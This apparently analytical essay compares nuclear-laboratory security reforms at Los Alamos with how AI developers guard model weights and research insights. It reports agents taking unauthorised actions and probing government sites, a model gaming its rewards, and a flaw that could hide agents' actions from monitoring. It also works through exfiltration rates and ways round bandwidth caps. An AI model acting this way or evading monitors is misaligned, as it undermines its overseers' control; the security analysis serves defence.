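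Some of RAND's urgent recommendations resemble what Los Alamos did with its disks and vaults. RAND advised companies to keep all copies of their model weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. It thought companies could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. But nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and RAND thought developing the technology to do so might take five years.

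In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers data centres at the highest security level. They wanted it to be easy to update and to let researchers stay productive, which DOE's rules often did not.

### Legal powers and money

At the weapons laboratories, the government decides what is secret, clears the people who may see it and can prosecute anyone who mishandles it.

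An AI company decides for itself what is secret. It can check applicants' backgrounds, but it cannot see intelligence files or grant clearances. It can dismiss or sue employees who leak information, and the government can prosecute people who steal trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The conviction came almost two years after his arrest, and the prosecution could not recover what he had taken.

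Private AI developers have a simpler chain of command than DOE and the NNSA, so their executives can reassign staff faster than an Energy Secretary could at Los Alamos. In August 2026, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

The companies also have more money. Los Alamos spent about $45 million over eight years on core security for its classified network. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published that year.

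Private AI developers have less reason to spend on security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while the benefit goes mostly to the public. The contractors that ran the laboratories had a similar problem, but the government could cut their fees. Competition makes the problem worse for AI companies. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

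### Foreign staff and rival employers

Foreign researchers are even more important to AI companies than to the weapons laboratories. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). According to 80,000 Hours, more than half took their first degree there. Both figures cover researchers worldwide, and Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China to work, so the figures do not show how many Chinese citizens work at American companies.

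Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of the companies' technical staff were not American citizens, and that some of them held jobs nobody else could fill. Her figures were informal, and her figure for xAI referred to "East Asian" staff, which describes ancestry, not citizenship. After the Wen Ho Lee case, security planners should be careful not to confuse the two.

Congress was able to ban citizens of four countries from visiting the weapons laboratories because other people could do most of the work there. A similar rule at an AI company might remove the people who designed the model. Thiergart instead wanted to screen anyone willing to work on the American side, using new checks that would be quicker than government clearances.

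AI researchers can also leave more easily than weapons designers. A nuclear physicist who leaves Los Alamos because of its rules would find much the same rules at Livermore, but an AI engineer can choose from several rich companies. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that if engineers had to live in rural North Dakota, "they’re going to go work at a startup". Los Alamos lost programmers to the private sector in 2000 even though it had not asked them to relocate.

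### Guarding a product that millions use

Unlike the weapons laboratories, which give the public no access to warheads, AI companies sell access to their models, and customers can learn a good deal about a model from its answers.

Distillation means training a new model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, using go-betweens to get around geographical restrictions and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

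A company could guard its files perfectly and still lose some of its advantage to distillation, which does not copy the weights. Researchers have also reconstructed part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put a model on the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A company can limit suspicious accounts, but it will lose business if it also blocks honest customers.

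### Which laboratory reforms would be easier

These differences help some of the laboratories' reforms and hinder others.

| Laboratory reform | At an AI company | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting classified disks | Easier | Model weights are a few very large files, although the company needs copies wherever it serves the model |
| Removing ways to copy files | Easier for weights, harder for insights | Copying terabytes takes time, while an insight may fit in a text message |
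| Putting one person in charge of security | Easier | The chief executive can move staff and money without an act of Congress |
| Checking staff before giving them access | Harder | Companies cannot grant clearances, and applicants who tire of waiting can join a rival |
| Restricting access by nationality | Much harder | Foreign citizens are employees in essential jobs, not just visitors |
| Fining the operator or cutting its fee | Harder | The government does not own the company or pay for most of its work |
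| Sending in outside inspectors | Harder | The company can choose the inspectors and limit what they see |

A company's managers can make most of the easier reforms on their own, but the others usually need a law, an agreement with the government or cooperation between competitors.

### The case for government-grade secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI like a weapons programme in Situational Awareness (2024). He expected AI systems to match human abilities within a few years and called AI companies' secrets the most important the United States would have. In his view, the companies guarded them no better than an ordinary start-up, and anyone could learn some of them at a San Francisco party or by looking through an office window.

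He wanted the computers that train models and those that serve customers kept in data centres with no outside connection, guarded like the most secure military bases. All researchers would work in secure government-style rooms, have clearances and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He thought companies could greatly improve their security by themselves, but that only the government could protect them against China's best efforts.

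Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that such rules would slow American research. He argued that a company that loses 10 per cent of its speed may fall behind its rivals, but if every company accepts the same rules, the country keeps most of its lead. He added that companies would suffer less if they tightened security gradually than if they waited for the strict rules he expected the government to impose eventually.

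This is a good argument for common rules, and the laboratories' experience supports acting early. Los Alamos reformed in a hurry after each scandal, and the 2004 shutdown showed how costly that could be. But Aschenbrenner compared working at 90 per cent of the current speed with losing the whole lead, which assumes that strict secrecy would stop every leak and anything less would stop none. Clearances and vaults did not stop the theft from Los Alamos in 2006. Nobody knows whether the slowdown would be 10 per cent, either. Thiergart, who also wants the highest level of security, thought the strict separation of information usual in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

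He predicted that important breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The public evidence since then, including the Google conviction and the distillation campaigns, does not show that spies gave Chinese companies the breakthroughs he had in mind.

### Whether it can be done

In their AI Frontiers article, Tschirhart and Stockton doubted that a government-run AI project could keep its secrets. (This is not the Stockton who had pushed for diskless computers at DOE.) The government would have to vet a workforce that includes many people born in China, and an ordinary background check can take months or years. The project would compete with rich companies for engineers who could refuse to live in isolation. To protect its models and buildings, it would also need defences that nobody has invented.

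Nevo thought some of these worries were exaggerated. He told AI Frontiers that the highest level of security would not require everyone to work in a sealed room, because most staff do not need to read the full weights directly. Only small groups would work under the strictest rules, which resembles John Hamre's idea of guarding a few sensitive islands at the laboratories.

But Nevo was talking about weights, while Aschenbrenner wanted to protect insights too. The 2026 study, which Nevo co-wrote, found that protecting insights at the higher levels would mean much wider restrictions on daily work. A company could isolate a model's weights, but insights spread through the whole office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

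Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at each AI company needed the details of a given breakthrough, and he noted that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. If he is right, companies could protect their most important insights without isolating everyone. The trading firms' example is encouraging, though they usually guard against competitors rather than intelligence services.

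### Secrecy, safety research and power

Strict secrecy can also get in the way of people trying to make AI safe. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's firing in autumn 2026 of three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The three had warned colleagues that new designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

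Outside evaluators of AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a safety nonprofit, nearly the same access as its own employees, but told its staff not to share details of model architecture, a model's basic design, because those details were likely to leak. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research assess its safety systems, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could publish. If a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor, outsiders without access to the design may struggle to find out.

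The nuclear complex partly solved this problem by giving its inspectors security clearances. GAO's auditors, for instance, could report the details to the government and publish a general account. AI evaluators could work the same way, although the public would have to trust people who could not reveal everything they knew.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only the government can protect the most advanced models, security becomes a reason to bring them under government control or to leave them with one or two companies. Fewer people would then know what the systems could do, and employees would find it harder to warn anyone else. The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee shows how badly the government can mishandle a suspected insider. Aschenbrenner feared a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government stole and used the models. Strong security helps prevent that, so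 the argument is mostly about who should control access to the models and who should oversee the people who do.

### How secure the companies are

No company publishes an independently checked RAND level for its whole business, so the available figures are mostly informed guesses. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies had almost reached SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were well behind, and stressed that the companies had not stated this publicly. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3.

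Both estimates are below the level of security needed to stop a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, a system that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic had also limited how much data could leave its network, but it used software for this, and SL4 calls for hardware.

The companies' own security commitments are hard to test. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that assesses their safety plans, noted that Google DeepMind gives few details about the security levels for its models and calls them only recommendations. Anthropic says it has implemented its own standard for protecting its model weights against most attackers.

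Several incidents in 2026 suggest that even SL3 may be generous for information other than weights:

- In April, outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day it announced a limited release, using access that the company had given a contractor. Anthropic had also exposed source code for one of its products by mistake.
- In July, three security researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach some internal systems, including the company's main store of code.
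- In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's internal messaging system, where staff discuss sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records.

According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report, Cathedral got into the messaging system in less than 12 hours. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such messages could reveal how a company trains its models even if nobody took the weights.

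The most serious accusation concerned an insider. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. The case had not gone to trial when Reuters published its report in November, but protecting weights does not stop an insider from recording meetings.

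Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone who could read the company's code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. GAO had found much the same fault on the classified network at Los Alamos in 2009. OpenAI said that it stored its most sensitive work separately, with strict access controls, that its main code repository did not contain the model weights, and that it now reviewed its internal tools regularly. It also denied neglecting security, saying it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection.

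On 2 November, days after the start-up Cathedral said it had hacked Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral on its next round of security tests. An outside team that has just broken into a rival is a useful tester, but OpenAI chose the team and could decide how much of its findings to publish.

### What the law can compel

Federal law can punish someone who steals a company's secrets, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the government would force AI companies to protect them better. Officials have mostly offered help instead. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, gave the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate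 Deployment of AI*. The agencies would help vet staff, share intelligence, run joint tests and strengthen data centres.

Government help reduces some of the biggest differences between a company and a laboratory. If the government vets AI researchers, for example, a company gains part of what a clearance provides. But a company, unlike a laboratory, can decline the checks if it finds them too slow.

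The companies also made promises of their own at the White House. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

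- controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's layers of oversight resemble the outside reports and internal review board at Los Alamos after 2007, but DOE could fine the contractor there for missing a deadline. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the heads of Microsoft and other companies attended the meeting without signing. It does not appoint an auditor or set a common testing method, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of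 its terms as "police yourselves". News coverage of the accord also focuses more on what models might do than on who might steal them.

Illinois will go further and require audits from 2028. Their effect on security will depend on what the auditors examine and what happens when they find a problem. Los Alamos had DOE's top inspection grade when two of its hard drives went missing in 2000.

A separate RAND report describes stronger options. The government could enforce security standards on high-risk developers, or make meeting them a condition of approval for federal work. An industry group could also certify its members. The accord and the June memorandum together come closest to the last of RAND's four models, self-regulation with more government help.

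Approving companies for federal work is the nearest equivalent to the fee that DOE paid its contractors, since in both cases the government uses its position as a customer. It would have more influence over a company that wanted military contracts than over one that made nearly all its money from sales to the public.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI delivered model weights to Los Alamos. The laboratory runs the company's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Because the weights were on its own machine, the laboratory could use the models without sending scientists' questions to OpenAI's servers.

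In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who have ties to Los Alamos, explained why the laboratories want such models. They argued that the United States cannot know which new threats AI makes possible without looking for them itself on a large scale. But they said in November 2025 that the national security community still had little ability to use the most powerful models for much of its important work, which they blamed on a lack of suitable computers and slow policy and purchasing processes. These delays matter more for AI than for most equipment, because a model on an isolated network falls behind the public version unless someone brings in a new one.

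CSIS worried about the links between the laboratories and the companies. Much of the laboratories' computing is outside their isolated classified networks, and the Trump administration wanted to share more scientific data with industry. A hacker who could not get into a laboratory might find the same data at a company with weaker defences. An attempt to steal a company's AI model from a laboratory's systems could also look like spying on nuclear weapons and provoke a stronger response than the thief expected. CSIS wanted the government to treat frontier AI as critical infrastructure, so that the companies would get more intelligence from it and faster help after an attack.

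The delivery also put the same kind of file under two sets of rules. DOE can order Los Alamos to lock up its copy, inspect the room and fine the contractor if it finds a fault. It has no such power over the copies that OpenAI keeps. A spy would probably go for whichever copy was easier to reach, so good security at Los Alamos does more to protect the laboratory's use of the model than to prevent the model's theft.

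The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that in May 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The government can set the rules for those systems, but the companies still decide how to protect the model weights they keep.

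## Applying the laboratories' methods at an AI developer

An AI developer could protect its model weights much as Los Alamos eventually protected its disks. It would count the copies, delete the ones it did not need, move the rest to a few places, stop researchers' machines from exporting weights, review requests for exceptions and ask outsiders to test the result. Los Alamos did most of this between 2003 and 2009, in a muddled order and usually after something had gone wrong.

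Counting copies comes first because a company cannot move or delete those it has forgotten. But it should block the obvious ways to take copies out while it is still counting. Los Alamos similarly closed its USB ports about 20 months before it had converted most of its classified computers.

### Counting the copies

Training a model leaves many versions of it behind. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate stages, so that they can go back if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed a model in training was gaming its rewards, discarded three days of work and resumed from a checkpoint. Other copies may be on back-up systems, at cloud providers or with customers, as OpenAI's weights are at Los Alamos. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights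 on their own laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centres.

The company has to decide whether its register will count partly trained checkpoints, compressed versions and files split into parts, and then keep to that definition, which Los Alamos did not do. A narrow definition keeps the register short but could leave out models worth stealing, such as one that is nine-tenths trained.

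An AI developer can inventory its model weights with a program that searches its storage for very large files, so nobody needs to sign an inventory sheet without looking, as someone at Los Alamos did. But the program can search only the systems it can reach, and the inventory has failed if anyone later finds weights that are not in the register. According to RAND, which cited press reports about Meta and Mistral, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked by 2024 and could not be recovered.

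Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, both from August 2026, gives the number of copies the company holds.

### Deleting some and moving the rest

Los Alamos destroyed more than half of its classified disks soon after counting them, but staff had earlier destroyed some without recording it. A company should therefore log each deletion and have a second person confirm it. It should also check the back-ups, from which Los Alamos staff recovered a list of files that Wen Ho Lee had deleted.

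How many old checkpoints to keep is a matter of judgement. Anthropic needed one from a few days earlier, and would be less likely to need one from two years earlier. A company that deletes too many will find out when it needs one that is gone, but the register will keep growing if it deletes too few.

A developer would put its remaining weights on a few systems, much as Los Alamos put its disks in central libraries, and decide who could have standing access, meaning access without asking each time. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. OpenAI says it has reduced standing privileges in its research environment, but it does not mention weights. Neither company gives a number, so outsiders cannot judge how large the reductions were.

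The automated accounts are a newer problem than any Los Alamos had. Thiergart wanted companies to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, since they work inside the data centre and may one day act against the company's wishes. If a company removed people's access to the weights but let its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) read them, the weights would be only partly protected.

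Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. These clusters resemble the Super vault-type rooms at Los Alamos and, like them, make it more important to limit what each administrator can access. An account that still had access to the model weights after months without using it would be an early sign of trouble.

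### Closing the ways out

Los Alamos adopted a diskless design that lets people use a file without copying it, and the same design suits model weights. RAND recommended interfaces that resist copying, so a researcher can query the model while the weights stay on the server.

Data can also leave over the network. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so someone has to permit each connection. This is an engineered control, but it depends on someone configuring the software correctly. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed the discovery of a gap in its network restrictions.

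RAND therefore also suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It listed these among the more advanced measures that companies should start developing early because they could take years to complete.

Suppose a company caps the link from its model weights to the outside world at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second. A one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits, would take about 93 days to leave. A one-page note on a research insight, with about 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would take about 0.02 seconds.

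| Speed of the link | One-terabyte weights file | One-page note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About a fortieth of a second |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | 24 seconds |

A 93-day transfer would give the company time to notice the theft. It would also make the stolen model less valuable, since Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. But compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer to about 23 days, and sending different parts through 100 capped links at once would cut it to less than a day. The company therefore has to monitor the total traffic across all links as well as the traffic on each one.

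Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Nobody did when the system at Los Alamos flagged Wen Ho Lee. A developer could test its response by slowly sending out a harmless file the size of its model weights and counting the days until someone intervenes.

The cap is much easier to accept in research than in a product. If each customer receives text at about 200 characters per second, 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 600 customers at a time. A company serving a million at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, and an attacker could send out the whole file of weights over a link that fast in under an hour and a half. The company could split the service into many small groups of servers, each with its own cap, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard.

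These measures do little to protect the one-page note. Even a cap a thousand times stricter would delay it by less than half a minute, and the researcher could memorise it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which an attacker might obtain an insight, including through conversations and screens that a visitor can see. They recommended compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold all of it. They also thought a company should protect its weights first, because a thief can work out some of the techniques behind a model from its weights.

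Mathur reported that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. That would protect insights stored in code and documents, but a departing researcher would still remember some of them.

### Handling exceptions

When scientists at Los Alamos wanted to keep an ordinary classified computer, the laboratory asked them what alternatives they had and how long they needed it. An AI developer could ask the same questions of staff who want access to model weights. The most likely applicants would be researchers who study a model's inner workings, including those who do so for safety, and engineers who need direct access to make the model run faster.

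A company would have to decide who can approve a request and when the approval lapses. It should worry if it approves almost every request or if temporary exemptions never end.

The closest published example is OpenAI's treatment of its paused research in August 2026. The company considered each workload separately, letting some resume under new controls and requiring changes to others first. It moved safety and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended, into the new environments before other research. That order makes security rules less likely to delay safety research.

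Anthropic has described how such a process can go wrong. Its automated monitors flagged flaws in some of its model-training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The flaws did not involve stolen weights, but a tired reviewer could just as easily approve a request for access without proper scrutiny.

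### Asking outsiders to test the result

GAO's specialists found weaknesses at Los Alamos that the laboratory's own tests had missed. RAND wanted AI companies to hire outside testers who could realistically imitate the attackers the companies feared. An AI developer's main choices are who picks the testers, what they may attack and what they may publish.

AI developers have done much of their testing themselves. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. This total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

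OpenAI has allowed a stronger check by outside reviewers. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One vulnerability could have kept hundreds of an AI agent's actions out of the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

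Confirming that security faults have been fixed is as important as finding them. In 2007 a federal team returned to Los Alamos to confirm that the laboratory had closed its computer ports. An AI developer could include a second visit in its testers' contract. If a serious incident followed a clean report, that would suggest the testers had looked in the wrong places, as DOE's inspectors did at Los Alamos in 1999.

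### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their most important work after AI agents took unauthorised actions. No one had stolen weights, but as management decisions the pauses had much in common with the 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Conditions for restarting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, July 2004 | Apparently missing disks and an injury | Almost everything | Self-assessment, repairs, approval by laboratory and federal managers | Low-risk work resumed within about five weeks, the last activities after ten months |
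| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Unauthorised actions by agents, then signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Some use of its most advanced models in research, and two weeks of training | Stronger isolation and monitoring for each workload | The largest planned training run began on 28 August, with some smaller ones still on hold |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models during cybersecurity tests | Outside cyber evaluations, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training | New automatic monitoring, and testers' agreement to a set of practices | Evaluations and most training had resumed by 31 August |
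| OpenAI, September 2026 | An unauthorised action in a training run | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further security testing | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back larger runs for future versions of Astra, its new model, until it had raised the security requirements for training them.

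Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic then paused cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models by outside testers. Before restarting them, it asked the testers to check that their test environments were sealed and to monitor each test as it ran. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

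In its second pause, OpenAI stopped one training run over an incident on 20 September and later decided to pause other work on its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the first decision, so the wider pause was probably shorter. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

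Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, which involved federal websites. Those incidents may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI gave the September incident as the reason in its report.

The companies stopped the riskiest work, let much of the rest continue and restarted in stages, as Los Alamos could have done in 2004. That is why their pauses lasted weeks instead of ten months. But they decided for themselves when to restart, whereas Los Alamos needed approval from federal officials.

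OpenAI's second pause also raises doubts about the first. The company had spent part of August isolating risky research from the internet and testing that isolation, but the September incident exposed a gap in its network restrictions 23 days after its largest run had restarted. Either the August tests missed the gap or someone created it afterwards. Los Alamos had gone through a similar cycle of incidents and repairs. Before the second restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, but it expects to have to pause again.

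### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. That use continues after a pause ends. Astra's release slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused", according to a remark quoted by Fortune (2026).

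The government paid for most of the shutdown at Los Alamos, but an AI company and its investors pay for a pause themselves, so managers have a stronger reason to keep it short, whether or not the repairs are ready. Anthropic warned potential investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report published by NDTV on the company's filing for a stock-market listing.

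Anthropic has also paused to prevent a theft. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The stock-market filing also mentioned a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of weights, which may be the same delay.

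Smaller research projects continued during this delay, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He promised to extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

Delaying the training before anything has gone wrong improves on the laboratories' record, since DOE's pauses in 1999 and 2004 both followed a scandal or an apparent loss. The condition for ending the delay is weaker, however, because Anthropic's managers will judge for themselves whether they are satisfied, whereas the 2007 compliance order at Los Alamos set deadlines backed by fines. The training had not yet begun in early December.

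### What employees accepted

In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left model training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their usual jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. In November the company said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to security work, including some senior technical leaders.

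These moves suggest that AI researchers and engineers will accept a large interruption when they know what would end it. But the account comes from the company itself and leaves out whether anyone objected or left. Anthropic also said that many of its employees had signed a letter calling for AI companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Their signatures show support for slowing the whole industry, which is easier to accept than a rule that slows only their own work.

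If OpenAI's monitoring raises a highest-priority alarm, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Baker and Hamilton had warned that fear of punishment kept people at Los Alamos quiet. A clear instruction to stop should make it easier for staff to speak up, provided that managers do not punish them for false alarms.

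The demands on people's daily lives are harder to meet. Thiergart thought that none of the leading engineers wanted to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, though she cited no survey. At OpenAI, however, some employees had wanted tighter security. The dispute over the three safety researchers the company fired resembles the weapons scientists' complaints after 1999 about unclear rules.

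Most of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI described in August applied to computers and AI agents. Blocking outbound traffic or removing an unused permission may annoy researchers, but it does not require them to have their bags searched, take lie-detector tests or ask permission to attend conferences. RAND's higher levels of protection for insights would restrict researchers' travel and conversations, and there is little public evidence of how many researchers would stay under such rules.
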